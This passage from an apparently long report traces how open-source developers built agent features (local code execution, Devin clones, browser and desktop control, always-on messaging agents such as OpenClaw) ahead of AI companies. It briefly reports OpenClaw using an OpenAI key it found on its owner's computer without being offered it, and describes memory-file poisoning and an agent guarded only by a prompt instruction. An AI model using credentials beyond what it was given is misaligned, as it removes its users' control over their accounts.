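| Clock starts | Claude Code preview, 24 February 2025 | Codex CLI, 16 April 2025 | Claude Code general release, 22 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
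| Open Interpreter's repository, 14 July 2023 | 591 days | 642 days | 678 days |
| Open Interpreter's launch, 3 September 2023 | 540 days | 591 days | 627 days |

The best single estimate of the outsiders' lead is 540 days, from the launch of Open Interpreter to the first version of Claude Code that outsiders could try. The lead may have been longer, since Latent Space described AutoGPT as acting on users' own computers before Open Interpreter existed.

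OpenAI had the whole loop working by March 2023, so a lack of know-how cannot explain this lead. Running the loop in a sandbox for about two million subscribers was much harder than running it on one person's laptop, and Lucas could skip the servers, isolation and limits that OpenAI needed.

As with self-directed agents, the developers may have waited because a company has more to lose than a volunteer if an agent wipes a customer's disk. When OpenAI announced plugins, it said it was releasing them gradually to study their use and safety problems. The local tools that OpenAI and Anthropic eventually released had restrictions. Codex CLI's instructions to the model, which Willison quoted, mention user approvals and a sandbox, this time on the user's own computer.

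Another possible reason is that earlier models were not good enough at long programming tasks to make such a product worth selling. Anthropic released Claude Code on the same day as its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent*, reported that OpenAI released Codex CLI with its o3 and o4-mini models. That timing fits the explanation, but companies also like to announce new products together.

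The market turned out to be large. Codex had more than 3 million weekly users by April 2026, according to *Codex CLI at One Year* (Vaughan, 2026), although by then it also included a desktop app and a cloud version.

### An open-source Devin, at first only in name

Outsiders also copied commercial agents, some of which other outsiders had built. On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, described an agent with a command line, a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox. Cognition published a demo but gave only a few people access to Devin itself.

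OpenDevin, an open-source copy of Cognition's Devin later renamed OpenHands, was started on the day Cognition announced Devin, by US dates. Zaninotto's audit dates the first commit to 13 March, while *One Year of OpenHands* (Neubig, 2025) gives the start date as 12 March. Time zones can explain the difference, since GitHub (2024) recorded the repository's creation at 03:33 UTC on 13 March, which was still the evening of 12 March in the United States.

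Hevesi (2024), in *OpenHands*, interviewed three early contributors about how the project, an open-source copy of Devin, started. Robert Brennan found it by searching the web for an open-source Devin, when the repository held only a paragraph promising to build one. Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed that it had already collected a "ridiculous number of stars". He used Claude to make a mock-up of Devin's interface, with no agent behind it yet, so that other people would have something to build on.

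A working version came later, but the contributors did not say when. In the early README on GitHub, they warned that OpenDevin was unstable and promised a stable release in the coming weeks. By then it could run commands inside Docker, a program that isolates software from the rest of the computer. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenDevin* preserves a later README, which says that the agent can reach only one folder on the user's machine and warns that it may change or delete the files there. The agent therefore had less freedom than Open Interpreter, but unlike Code Interpreter, it could work on the user's actual files.

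Codel, another open-source answer to Devin, is a better measure of the copying lag. Its developer announced the first release on 24 March in *I created an open-source developer AI agent (alternative to Devin)* (2024), so the lag was 12 days or less for a version that strangers could download. Codel had the same three tools as Devin (a terminal, a browser and a code editor), though it may not have worked as well. The creator of a third copy, Devika, built its first version in about 20 hours, according to E2B (2024).

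Cognition's announcement made Devin easier to copy, even though the code was secret. Brennan recalled that the demo video had shown everyone what was possible and which features to build. Xingyao Wang, then a doctoral student, spent an hour studying the demo to work out how Cognition had prompted the model. Wang was already researching similar agents and had planned to build something like Devin in the fifth year of the doctorate. OpenDevin could draw on that earlier work, so the short lag is a poor measure of how long it takes to develop such an agent from scratch.

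Most people still could not use Devin in mid-April, so Codel, like the early clones of Code Interpreter, reached the public before the product it copied. The lag would therefore be negative in both cases if measured from the original product's public release. Outsiders needed only a demonstration to start building.

### OpenCode and its two histories

OpenCode's first commit, on 21 March 2025, came 25 days after the preview of Claude Code. The project's complicated history affects how to interpret that date.

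OpenCode began as TermAI, written by the programmer Kujtim Hoxha. An early README, preserved as OpenCode's *TermAI*, describes a terminal assistant that could run commands, search files and modify code, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The program was "not yet ready for production use", and the simple installation command was marked as coming soon, but a programmer could download the code and build it.

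The project took the name OpenCode on 21 April. The README from that day (OpenCode, 2025) lists tools for running shell commands, editing files and handing a task to a second agent. A user could allow an action once or for the whole session, or refuse it. The default model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released alongside Claude Code.

The developers later split. Hoxha continued the original project under the name Crush, according to Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCode*, while other contributors kept the OpenCode name and rewrote the program in another programming language. Zaninotto audited this second group's repository. The repository's first commit probably comes from TermAI's history. If so, the current program is newer than the repository.

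TermAI was publicly available by 21 April at the latest, 56 days after Anthropic previewed Claude Code. OpenAI released Codex CLI 51 days after the preview. Outsiders were therefore not clearly faster than a rival AI company, although OpenAI may have started work before the preview.

OpenCode may not have begun as a copy of Claude Code. Neither early README mentions Claude Code, and Open Interpreter had been running commands from the terminal since 2023. The evidence of copying is stronger for the rewritten version, whose developers said it used the same prompts as Claude Code. By September 2026 that version had 208,000 stars on GitHub, compared with 142,000 for Claude Code and 119,000 for Codex. Stars are a poor measure of which agent people used most, because Claude Code is closed source and its users have less reason to visit its repository.

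## Controlling browsers and desktops

Some services can only be used through a screen designed for people. To book a table on a restaurant's website, or change a setting in an old accounting program, an agent has to find the right box and button. A wrapper can turn a web page's underlying structure into a list of elements and let the model choose one. If the model accepts images, the wrapper can also send it a screenshot and have it choose where to click.

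In September 2022, outsiders published an agent that chose elements on web pages. In November 2023, outsiders published one that used screenshots to decide where to click. Anthropic released its own version in October 2024, and OpenAI did so in January 2025.

### Choosing from a list of elements

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, code that describes every heading, link and button. The browser arranges these in a tree called the document object model (DOM), which a program can read and convert to text. The README in Browser Use's *browser-use* (2024), an open-source tool that connects models to browsers, has a sample task: find the cheapest one-way flight from Bali to Oman on 12 January 2025 on Google Flights. With an invented and much shortened list of elements, a run based on page structure would go like this:

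1. The wrapper opens the page and numbers the elements that a user can act on: 1 is the field "Where from?", 2 is "Where to?", 3 is "Departure" and 4 is the "Search" button.
2. The model reads the task and the list, and asks to type "Bali" into element 1.
3. The wrapper types it. The page opens a menu of airports, so the wrapper makes a new list.
4. The model picks an airport, fills in the other two fields in the same way and asks for a click on "Search".
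5. The flights reach the model as text. It compares the prices and reports the lowest.

The browser has the exact position of the "Search" button, so the click cannot land in the wrong place. Failures more often come from the list of elements. If the wrapper leaves one out, the model cannot choose it, and if the wrapper keeps them all, a long page may not fit in the context window.

Nat Friedman's *natbot*, an early agent, used GPT-3 to drive a browser. Its to-do list includes a better way to turn the DOM into text and support for more than one tab. Later models had larger context windows, but agents could still exceed them. In 2025, a user of a browsing agent described in Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) posted an error message from a run that had reached 419,624 tokens, when the model's limit was 128,000.

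Converting a page to text also throws away its appearance. Josh Bickett, who worked on a commercial browsing agent at the start-up HyperWrite, recalled in *The Self-Operating Computer Framework* that models struggled to understand a page from its HTML alone. The developers of Taxy, which controlled a browser with GPT-4, warned that "Many workflows fail or confuse the agent", according to Changelog's *Automate your browser with GPT-4*.

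*ActGPT*, another early project, had GPT-3 write short programs for Selenium, a tool that automates browsers. Its developer, yihuihe, reasoned that the model had not been trained to use a browser but had been trained on plenty of code.

Logins are a problem however the agent sees the page, because a newly opened browser is not signed in to anything. Browser Use lets the user supply a file of cookies, the small records that websites use to recognise returning visitors. A programmer can also add an action that makes the agent stop and ask a person for information. OpenAI's Operator hands control to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep programs out.

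### Clicking on a screenshot

Desktop programs have no HTML to read, but they do have a screen. Bickett's Self-Operating Computer gave a model a screenshot and four possible actions: click, write, press a key, or declare the task done. In its first successful run, the objective was to write a poem in a new note window. With invented coordinates, the steps were these:

1. The wrapper sends the model the objective, a screenshot and instructions on how to reply.
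2. The model asks for a click 30% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down.
3. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the wrapper converts this to the point (576, 432). PyAutoGUI, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard, moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. The model replies with a poem, and PyAutoGUI types it into the note.
5. The model sees the finished poem in a new screenshot and declares the task done.

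A note window is a large target, but a button might be only 16 pixels wide, extending 8 pixels to either side of its centre. Even if the model's position is exact, rounding it to a whole percentage can shift the click by half a percentage point, or 9.6 pixels, and miss the button. In practice the position was a guess, and Bickett drew a grid over the screenshot to help the model estimate it. OthersideAI's *Self-Operating Computer Framework*, an early README, listed more accurate clicks as a primary goal and proposed using keyboard shortcuts instead of the mouse where they would do.

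Open Interpreter, which started as a tool for running code, used separate software to locate targets on the screen for the model. In version 0.2.0, from around New Year 2024, the model could name on-screen text or describe an icon, and the software would find it and move the mouse there. Open Interpreter's *Releases* describes a later component, called "point", that combined several open-source models to locate these targets. The developers said it could interpret simple interfaces with distinct icons, and that more general solutions were still to come.

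### A lead of eleven months on desktops and two years in browsers

Friedman wrote *natbot* (2022) in a weekend, according to Bickett. Its repository dates from 23:42 UTC on 29 September 2022. It was public by the next day, when Willison (2022) linked to it in *nat/natbot* and recommended reading its prompt. Bickett remembered a demonstration from mid-2021 in which GPT-3 navigated the web and bought a pair of AirPods, so natbot may not have been the first agent of its kind, but anyone could download its code.

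The Self-Operating Computer is harder to date. Bickett began with LLaVA-1.5, an open model from October 2023 that accepts images, but could not get it to work reliably. On 6 November, OpenAI opened an API for a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. Bickett connected it, saw it write the poem, and released the code on about 26 November. A directory entry, *Self-Operating Computer* (2025), says the project started on 4 November. The lag between model and wrapper is therefore about 20 days if measured to the public release, or minus two days if measured to the start of the project.

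Anthropic announced computer use on 22 October 2024 as a public trial for programmers. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the company said it was teaching Claude general computer skills instead of building a separate tool for each task, and warned that the feature was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Programmers still needed a wrapper, because they had to provide the computer themselves and send Claude the screenshots (Willison, *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, 2024).

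OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025 (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). The agent had its own remote browser and needed no wrapper from outside developers. In July, OpenAI integrated it into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent".

| Affordance | First outside version considered | Developer's own version | Outsiders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a browser | natbot, 30 September 2022 | Anthropic's computer use, 22 October 2024 | 753 days |
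| Controlling a browser | natbot, 30 September 2022 | OpenAI's Operator, 23 January 2025 | 846 days |
| Controlling a desktop | Self-Operating Computer, about 26 November 2023 | Anthropic's computer use, 22 October 2024 | About 331 days |

The figures for browsers depend on what counts as control. OpenAI's browsing plugin came only 174 days after natbot, but it was built to find and read pages, while an agent that books a flight also has to fill in forms and press buttons. The figure for desktops is more reliable because Anthropic's feature and Bickett's worked in much the same way, using screenshots and mouse actions.

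Browser Use's repository dates from 31 October 2024, nine days after Anthropic's announcement and 84 days before Operator. It combined screenshots with HTML and worked with many companies' models, which suggests it was not simply a copy of Anthropic's tool, despite the short gap. In a post on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, its makers said they started it because no existing tool let any language model use a browser.

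The same post describes a clearer case of copying. Users began asking for a hosted version of Browser Use as soon as Operator came out, and the company released one within four days. It could move that fast because the agent already existed and needed only a website and servers.

### Copies within a day or two

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gave itself 24 hours to reproduce OpenAI's deep research. It published its version on 4 February 2025, two days after OpenAI released the original. Other programmers published open versions while Hugging Face was working, so outsiders may have needed less than two days to copy it.

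Both sides reported scores on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. One asks which fruits in a particular painting were also on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner that was later used as a film prop. The agent has to identify the fruits, work out which ship it was and find the menu.

| System | Correct answers on GAIA |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without an agent | Under 7% |
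| Magentic-One, an earlier open agent from Microsoft | About 46% |
| Hugging Face's copy | 55.15% |
| OpenAI's deep research | 67.36% |

The copy answered about 55% of the questions correctly and the original about 67%. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* gives the previous best result as 63.64%, so an agent that scored higher than the copy existed before the original was released.

Hugging Face blamed much of the gap on its text-only browser, which it had taken from Magentic-One. Aymeric, who worked on the copy, wrote on Hacker News that it was "not there yet" and mainly needed better web browsing. Several users waited in long queues for the online demo and then got an error because the conversation was too long for the model.

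The best idea in the copy was to let the model write its actions as code. A short program can run four searches of five steps each in one action, while an agent that requests tools one at a time might need twenty requests. When Hugging Face switched the same set-up to requests in JSON, a common format for structured data, the score fell from 55% to 33%. This drop came from changing the wrapper alone, and it was nearly twice the gap between the copy and the original.

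Outsiders copied Manus even faster. The Chinese start-up Monica launched this general-purpose agent on Thursday 6 March 2025 (Cheng, 2025, *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek*), but people needed an invitation to use it. Four programmers from MetaGPT, an open-source agent project, said they built OpenManus, a copy that needed no invitation, in under three hours. Its repository (MetaGPT, 2025, *OpenManus*) dates from 14:08 UTC on 6 March, at most about 22 hours after the launch, since that Thursday began in Beijing at 16:00 UTC on 5 March. Another programmer had already started a separate copy with the same name at 10:42 UTC, according to its repository listing (henryalps, 2025, *OpenManus*).

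Manus was a third-party wrapper, which made it easier to copy. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) reports that a user obtained code from Manus's sandbox and found that it used Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and Browser Use. Monica's chief scientist, Yichao Ji, confirmed the basic design and said Manus also used customised versions of Qwen, a family of open models. OpenManus also relied on Browser Use, and on the demonstration code that Anthropic had published for computer use. MetaGPT's programmers could build OpenManus in an afternoon because most of the parts were already free to download.

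The quality of Manus and OpenManus cannot be compared from their launch versions. Manus scored 86.5% on GAIA's easiest questions, 70.1% on the middle level and 57.7% on the hardest, according to Flensted's *Manus AI Statistics and Facts (2025)*. OpenAI's deep research had scored 74.3%, 69.1% and 47.6%. The Decoder noted that the company behind Manus had revealed too little for others to check its claim easily. MetaGPT released OpenManus without a score, and "Comprehensive Benchmarks" was still unticked on its to-do list. OpenManus used GPT-4o by default, so even a perfect copy of Manus's software might have behaved differently.

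### Computer use as a standard feature

Operator ran on Computer-Using Agent, a special model that OpenAI trained to work with the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen. Google did something similar with its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, announced on 7 October 2025 in *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*. In 2026 both companies moved the ability into their general models. *Introducing GPT-5.4* presents GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with native computer use, and The Next Web (2026) dates its release to 5 March. Google later built the feature into Gemini 3.5 Flash.

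A programmer can now let a model operate a computer by adding a ready-made tool to an ordinary API request, as Google's *Computer Use* shows. The model returns mouse and keyboard actions in a format it learned in training. A wrapper still has to carry out those actions and send back the next screenshot, but it no longer needs a grid or a separate program to find the buttons.

OSWorld, a test of ordinary tasks on a full operating system, gives an idea of the improvement. People complete 72.4% of its tasks.

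| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Best earlier system using only screenshots | 7.8% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only screenshots | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |

CMOtech reported the GPT-5.4 score, which comes from a revised version of the test called OSWorld-Verified, so the rows are not strictly comparable. GPT-5.2 had scored 47.3% on that version. The Opus 4.8 figure is from The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, which lists Google's model at 78.4%.

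After models passed the human score, researchers wrote a harder test. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) sets 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original test. Long tasks leave much more room for error. If each call has a 1% chance of a mistake the agent cannot undo, it will get through 30 calls 74% of the time but through 318 calls only 4% of the time.

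OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. It also scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, not the share of tasks it finished. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, the test gives partial credit for each checkpoint an agent passes and separately counts the tasks it completes in full. An agent that passed nine of ten equal checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 90% without completing any task.

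### New models or outsiders' work?

On desktops, the arrival of new models determined how quickly outsiders could build working agents. Before November 2023, Bickett had a loop, a set of actions and a model that accepted images, but the combination was unreliable. Replacing LLaVA-1.5 with GPT-4 made it work well enough to show in public. Bickett was adjusting the software throughout, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the model was the largest change. Outsiders could not have produced the same demonstration much earlier with a model that could only read text.

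Training on screens probably improved the agents more than image input did. GPT-4 had been able to read screenshots for almost a year when Anthropic launched computer use, yet the best earlier score on OSWorld from screenshots alone was 7.8%. The later gains cannot all be due to this training, since the models also became better at reasoning and planning. Trials in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) provide more direct evidence. The model succeeded in ten out of ten attempts both at making a Spotify playlist and at adding a shopping list to a to-do app. It succeeded in only four out of ten with an online HTML editor, and OpenAI attributed the failures partly to the model having seen few similar interfaces in training.

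The model's success also depended on the user's instructions. When OpenAI asked it to find a concert hall in London, it succeeded in three attempts out of ten. When OpenAI added exact hours and a hint to check the website's filters, it succeeded in eight out of ten.

For browsers, however, outsiders did not have to wait for a new model. GPT-3 was already two years old when Friedman spent a weekend on natbot, and in the AirPods demonstration someone had used GPT-3 to make a purchase in 2021. This was another case of agent overhang, although GPT-3 was unreliable at controlling browsers.

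Agents built only for the web were also still competitive when Operator came out. On WebVoyager, a test on live websites, OpenAI's new model and the best earlier web agent both scored 87.0%. On WebArena, which uses imitation shops and forums, the new model scored 58.1%, against 57.1% for the best earlier agent and 78.2% for people. OpenAI's model used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, so it could do other work too, but for browsing alone its training gave it almost no advantage over the best existing agent.

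That tie is less certain than it looks. When the browser company Browserbase ran WebVoyager in 2025, OpenAI's agent scored 61.0%, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you*. Live websites change, and testers can set up and grade the same tasks differently, so a one-point difference between agents tested separately means little.

By 2026 some agents could control a browser without anyone having set them up to do it. Willison gave Claude Code, running the model Claude Fable, a screenshot of a web page and asked why the page had an unwanted scrollbar. A few minutes later it had opened a window in Willison's usual copy of Firefox and gone to the right part of the page, though Willison had not asked for any browser automation. Claude Code can run commands on the user's computer, which was apparently all that such a capable model needed to control the browser.

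## Agents that keep running and answer through messaging apps

Claude Code opened Firefox because Willison was at the keyboard and had asked a question. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, founder of the software company PSPDFKit, published a program, now called OpenClaw, that let people send such requests to their own computer from WhatsApp. Within days it could also run the agent on a timer, without a request.

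OpenAI already offered several parts of such an agent separately. Anthropic released a close equivalent of the chat link about four months after Steinberger did, and other developers took up to ten months to offer a complete always-on agent.

### From a phone to a finished action

In an always-on agent, a small program runs all the time and calls the model only when a message arrives or a timer goes off. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* calls this program the Gateway. It is a single long-lived process that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage.

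Suppose a user on a train texts the agent: "Tell Anna I'm running late and move our three o'clock to half past." The message takes this route:

1. WhatsApp delivers the text to the Gateway on the user's computer at home.
2. The Gateway checks that the sender has permission to use the agent, and finds the conversation that the text belongs to.
3. The wrapper builds a prompt from the agent's instruction files, the recent conversation and the new text, and sends it to the model.
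4. The model asks for the day's appointments. The wrapper fetches them using the user's calendar login. In later rounds the model moves the appointment and emails Anna.
5. The wrapper saves the exchange to disk.
6. The model's last reply goes back through the Gateway to WhatsApp and appears on the phone.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes the same cycle of intake, routing, execution and storage. Steps 3 and 4 are the ordinary agent loop. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), OpenClaw can pause that loop to get the user's approval before running a risky command. It can also run commands inside Docker.

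The timer starts the same loop without anyone sending a text. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025) describes a version from late December 2025 in which the Gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with a fixed all-clear phrase and the user gets no message. Otherwise, the user gets an alert.

The file HEARTBEAT.md can contain a plain checklist of what the model should look at. The user can ask the agent in a chat to add a daily calendar check, and the agent edits the file. The documentation for Clawdbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw, also suggests telling the agent to replace the checklist whenever it is out of date, which lets the agent partly decide what it will do unprompted.

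### Notes and keys

The agent's memory between sessions consists of files. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists the files the wrapper loads at the start of a session, including SOUL.md for the agent's personality, USER.md for facts about its owner and MEMORY.md for long-term knowledge. The agent can rewrite them during a session.

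OpenClaw also keeps a daily log. Before it compacts a long conversation, it runs a hidden turn in which the model can save anything worth keeping. A search tool finds old notes by keyword and by meaning, while BabyAGI searched only by meaning. Even so, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found memory across sessions "fairly unreliable" in its experiments, possibly because the wrapper does not put the daily logs into the prompt. It only instructs the model to read them, which the model may not do.

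The user's accounts determine much of what the agent can do. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview from February 2026, Steinberger described sending a voice message to an early version programmed to handle only text and images, and getting a sensible answer. The agent had used a general tool for running commands to inspect the unlabelled file, recognise it as audio and convert it. It then found an OpenAI key on the computer and used it to have the recording transcribed, though Steinberger had not offered the key for that purpose.

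OpenClaw stores such keys and login tokens as plain text in the user's home folder, according to *ASTELD* (2026). The personality and memory files are plain text too. An attacker who gets the agent to write a false instruction into one of these files can change the agent's behaviour in every later session.

### Three dates for OpenClaw

Steinberger had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025 and tried one with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that could read about a million tokens at once. It read Steinberger's WhatsApp history and answered questions about it, such as what made a particular friendship meaningful. Steinberger then dropped the idea, expecting AI companies to build something similar.

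The AI Corner quotes Steinberger's account of a rainy day in November when he had several agents running on his computer and no good way to send them a prompt from the kitchen. He built the first prototype in an hour. It passed each WhatsApp message to Claude Code and sent the answer back. Anthropic had already written the agent, so Steinberger only had to add the link to WhatsApp.

Willison (2026) traced the project's names through the history of its README. The dates of its early abilities come from Moltbot's *Changelog* (2025).

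| Date | Event | Days after first commit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | First commit, under the name Warelay | 0 |
| 25 November | Version 0.1.0 answers messages through Claude | 1 |
| 27 November | Version 1.2.0 wakes the agent every ten minutes | 3 |
| 3 December | Warelay becomes Clawdis | 9 |
| About 1 January 2026 | Interest takes off after a public trial on Discord | 38 |
| 4 January | Clawdis becomes Clawdbot | 41 |
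| 27 January | Clawdbot becomes Moltbot | 64 |
| 30 January | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw | 67 |
| 15 February | OpenClaw has 196,000 stars | 83 |

OpenClaw therefore existed on 24 November and could act on its own by 27 November, but it took another five weeks to attract many people. A few saw it earlier, including Felix Krause, who watched it gain new abilities in real time after Steinberger added him to a WhatsApp group with the bot on 13 December.

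Steinberger credited the surge to Discord, a chat service where strangers could watch the agent work and try to hack it. The agent had no sandbox at the time, and its sole protection was an instruction in its prompt to listen only to Steinberger. A popular video followed. The software had also improved since November, adding support for Telegram, and was now described as a "Personal AI Assistant", so publicity may not explain all the growth.

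Steinberger announced the final name in *Introducing OpenClaw*, where he reported more than 100,000 stars and two million visitors in a single week. In February the project had 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors (Willison, 2026). AutoGPT had fewer stars than that in November 2026, more than three and a half years after its launch. Many of the people who starred it may never have run it, because for a long time they could install it only by downloading the code and building it.

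The last two name changes began with a request from Anthropic, which thought "Clawd" was too close to "Claude". During the switch to Moltbot, strangers took the abandoned account names within seconds and used them to spread malware.

Steinberger said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote most of OpenClaw and that four to ten agents worked on it at a time. Fridman put the number of commits in January at 6,600. One person could therefore add features at the pace of a team, although the number of commits is a poor measure of progress when agents write them.

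### Which model release to count from

Steinberger almost certainly started OpenClaw before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, although the release and the project's first commit both date from 24 November 2025, an apparent lag of zero days between model and wrapper. The first README dates from 11:23 a.m. Central European Time, which was 2:23 a.m. at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. In his accounts of the project's origin, Steinberger never gives a new model as the reason.

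The software was not tied to one model either. According to the README for Clawdis (2025), by 7 December the developers had removed the separate connections to Claude, Codex and Gemini and kept only the one to Pi, the minimal wrapper that Grootendorst compared with OpenClaw.

The GPT-4.1 experiment was close to an earlier version, but it only answered questions. Steinberger's weekend project VibeTunnel came closer, because it used a web page to give remote access to the computer's terminals, where coding agents ran. Most of the idea was therefore in use before Opus 4.5.

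Claude Code's release is a better starting point for measuring the delay than any model's release, because the prototype needed Claude Code or something like it to work. Warelay's first commit came 186 days after Claude Code's general release. During those six months, the main obstacle to a simple version was that nobody had spent the hour needed to build one, which makes this another case of agent overhang.

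Opus 4.5 may still have helped OpenClaw spread. OpenClaw's documentation from late December used Opus 4.5 as the example model for the timer, and an agent that failed at ordinary errands would have attracted fewer admirers in January. Testing this would require running the same version of OpenClaw on an older model.

### What the developers offered before and after

OpenAI had already offered some of these features. In January 2025, ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks, which ran a prompt at a set time and notified the user. In September, OpenAI added Pulse, which researched topics overnight and presented the results in the morning. From October, programmers could assign work to Codex by mentioning it in Slack, a workplace chat service. All three ran on OpenAI's servers, without access to the user's computer.

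The United Nations University (UNU) calls OpenClaw the first project to bring agents from the terminal into messaging apps, but programmers could already use Codex in Slack. The claim is stronger if it means that OpenClaw was the first to combine a chat link, a timer and access to the user's own files and accounts.

Anthropic responded with Claude Code channels, which brought messages from Telegram and Discord into a session on the user's computer. Claude Code Digest (2026), a log of changes to the product's documentation, recorded them on 20 March 2026, and VentureBeat presented them as a rival to OpenClaw. According to Anthropic's instructions, messages arrive only while a session is open, so users who want the agent available all day must keep Claude Code running in the background themselves. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic turns Claude Code into an always-on AI agent*, therefore overstated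 what the product did.

Channels were also more restrictive than Steinberger's Discord trial. A user must pair a Telegram or Discord account using a code, and Claude Code silently drops messages from anyone else. If the agent needs permission for an action, it stops until the user responds. Some channels can forward the request to the user's phone.

Complete always-on agents from the big developers followed later in 2026. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), an AI-written summary of an Axios article from 20 September, describes Muse, from Meta, and Grok Bot, from SpaceX's AI division. Grok Bot runs continuously on its own computer in the cloud and can sign in to the user's apps. OpenAI unveiled always-on agents called Dots at its developer conference at the end of September, according to ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026), which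 summarises a WIRED report.

| Affordance | First outside version considered | Developer's own version | Outsiders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a schedule | Warelay 1.2.0, 27 November 2025 | ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, 14 January 2025 | −317 days |
| Chat link to an agent in the cloud or at home | Warelay 0.1.0, 25 November 2025 | Codex in Slack, 6 October 2025 | −50 days |
| Chat link to an agent on the user's own computer | Warelay 0.1.0, 25 November 2025 | Claude Code channels, 20 March 2026 | 115 days |
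| Always-on agent with the user's accounts | Warelay 1.2.0, 27 November 2025 | Grok Bot, by 20 September 2026 | Up to 297 days |

The last figure is an upper limit, because another developer may have done it sooner. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini Spark and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines among the always-on agents that launched or changed significantly in 2026, but gives no dates for them. As with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, an earlier outside version that went unnoticed would lengthen the positive leads.

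A fair estimate of the lead for the chat link to a home computer is 115 days, much shorter than the 540 days for running code on the user's own computer. The lead was shorter partly because Claude Code already ran on users' machines in 2026, so Anthropic only had to connect it to the chat apps.

OpenAI instead hired Steinberger, who announced the move on 15 February. OpenClaw was to pass to an independent foundation. Fortune (2026) reports that Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on servers and had also heard from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. OpenAI unveiled Dots seven and a half months after his announcement. If Steinberger's work went into them, OpenAI caught up partly by hiring the outsider who was ahead.

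### Hermes Agent and OpenClaw 2.0

Other outsiders copied OpenClaw before the large companies did. *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 21 February 2026 Karpathy was using "Claws" as a general name for agents like OpenClaw and describing them as a new layer on top of ordinary agents. Karpathy had noticed NanoClaw, a small alternative with a core of about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for one person to read.

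Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, became a more serious competitor. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* places its launch in February 2026, among a wave of similar agents that followed OpenClaw's popularity and early security problems. That was two to three months after Warelay and at least 20 days before Claude Code channels. Interest in Hermes grew only in late April and May, after new releases made it easier to use, whereas OpenClaw had attracted a large following in about five weeks.

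Hermes has a similar design. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes a long-running process connected to more than 20 messaging platforms, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes timed turns in which the agent sends nothing if it has nothing to report. Hermes differs most in how it learns. Grootendorst notes that it feeds skills, or reusable instructions for a task, back into its memory.

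OpenClaw's developers spent 2026 turning the weekend project into a product. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), published in September, lists changes to installation, memory, automations, security and collaboration. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), an October release, added full backups. By then the documentation included instructions for moving to OpenClaw from Hermes or Claude.

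## How a new model reaches existing agents within days

OpenClaw works with models from many companies, so its users can switch to a new model without switching agents. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenClaw supported it by 6 September. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, supported it on the first day. Both agents already had a loop, tools and memory, so their developers only had to connect the new model.

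Anyone with a working agent can now connect a new model by editing a line of text, where they once had to write a wrapper. The new model also gets access to everything the agent can already use. If an OpenClaw user has connected an email account and a calendar, Astra can use both from its first message.

### Tool calls move into the API

In early 2023, each wrapper had its own way of getting commands out of a model. AutoGPT relied on its prompt to set the format, and its code then had to find the command in the model's reply. A programmer who switched models might have to reword the prompt until the new model followed the format.

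OpenAI built this exchange into its API on 13 June 2023 and called it function calling. Programmers could now send tool descriptions in a separate part of the request. OpenAI had trained its models to answer with a tool's name and arguments in JSON.

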